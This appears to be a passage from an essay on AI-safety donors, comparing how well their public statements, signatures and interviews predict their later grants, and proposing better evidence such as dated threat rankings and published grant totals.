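The result for Moskovitz depends on how much an outsider reads into the missing signature. If it meant only that he did not support a six-month pause, he has not contradicted it, since a company can slow down without pausing. It was a poor guide to his broader attitude. His October 2025 remark that it would be better to go slower was a much better guide, but the comparison is unfair because by November 2026 the remark was only thirteen months old, while the missing signature was more than three and a half years old. Of his two choices in spring 2023, signing the extinction statement was the better guide to 2026, although it was easy to predict that he would still be worried.

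Tallinn's record is similar to Moskovitz's. His main fear has stayed the same since 2019, but he now works on preparing governments, which he once thought almost hopeless at short notice. In these few cases, donors' fears lasted longer than their opinions about what to do.

The cases are also hand-picked. Nobody wrote these predictions down in 2021 or 2023, and anyone who chooses them after seeing what happened can pick ones that favour the source they prefer. It would be fairer to write some now. One might be that Buterin will oppose the next serious plan to give one company a protected lead, and another that by the end of 2028 the Anthropic founders will have given more to AI safety than to global health. Outsiders who favour interviews and outsiders who favour grants could each assign a probability to every prediction and compare scores later. A high score would show that a source is useful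 for predicting what donors do, which is what a charity needs, but it would not prove that donors' fears caused their actions.

Political scientists have run a test like this on election promises. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Robert Thomson and colleagues checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries against what happened afterwards. Parties that governed alone kept more of their promises than parties that shared power. By analogy, a donor's words should predict what the donor does personally, such as lobbying or writing, better than they predict grants that other people choose. There seems to be no comparable study of donors, and Tallinn's pledge in ether, which he exceeded, is only one case.

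### What better evidence would look like

The direct answer in the analyst's calculation was stronger evidence than everything else she had, so the most useful thing outsiders could do is ask several donors to rank the threats. Each donor would need the same list of threats, the same definitions and the same deadline. Each should rank the threats by probability, by expected harm, and by the good that their own next $10 million would do. The last question should specify the donor's own money. One of the AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey about priorities commented that the answer depended heavily on who was giving the money and how. Donors should be able to say that two threats are tied, or that they don't know, because otherwise some will invent a ranking to fill in the form.

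Donors have reasons not to rank the risks publicly. Applicants would start describing their work as a response to whichever threat ranked first, so a group that detects viruses might present itself as a defence against rogue AI. Groups working on the threat ranked last would have more trouble raising money elsewhere, because other funders might take the ranking as a judgment of the groups themselves. Critics who already track these donors' spending and accuse them of spreading alarm could quote the ranking against them. A donor who later changed the order would have to explain why.

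Published reasons for grants and refusals would help because most grant lists leave out the proposals a donor turned down. If a donor funded ten projects on loss of control and ten on pandemics, the list would look balanced. But if 12 applications were on loss of control and 60 were on pandemics, the donor approved 83% of the first group and 17% of the second. Outsiders would still need the donor's reasons to tell whether the pandemic proposals were weak or the donor was less interested in pandemics. Publishing each refusal would be unkind to applicants and might put off other funders. A donor could instead publish yearly totals for each threat, including how many proposals it refused because the team was weak, someone else was already funding the work, or the threat was a low priority.

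In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a post on their blog Continuations, a couple who help fund research on climate change and AI risk explain why they signed the October 2025 statement after holding off on earlier appeals for a pause. They write that any good future requires both reversing global warming and avoiding existential risk from superintelligence. Someone who saw only their signature might have concluded that AI was their greatest fear, while someone who saw only their local projects in New York's Hudson Valley, which include a basic income pilot and a community learning centre, might have guessed that they worried most about lost jobs.

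Open letters could include a sentence of explanation from every signer, since few people write one when it is optional, as the comments on *Pacing the Frontier* showed. Its signers were employees of AI companies who might have been worried about their jobs, and 267 of them had signed anonymously by 28 July 2026. Donors have less reason not to explain, because they have no employer to upset.

The easiest improvement would be for donors to publish dated updates to their views. Buterin comes closest. He gave a number in 2023, gave a lower number and a reason in 2024, and noted at the top of his 2026 essay that he has "medium confidence in all of this". Moskovitz has done the harder part in private. He told Stratechery that he had set up "a bunch of falsifiable assumptions" about AI and that events had invalidated them. If he published those assumptions with their dates, outsiders could see what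 changed his mind and guess what would change it again. This would give critics a list of his mistakes, but he has already volunteered that he was wrong.

Some donors have given parts of this evidence, and they have sometimes suffered for it. The reaction to Moskovitz's reasons for the 2024 withdrawals can't have encouraged other foundations to explain themselves. No donor in this group is known to have published a dated ranking of the main AI threats by all three measures. Tallinn's answers to Perry came closest, but they are now five years old. Asking him the same question again, with seizure of power added to the list, would take only a few minutes.
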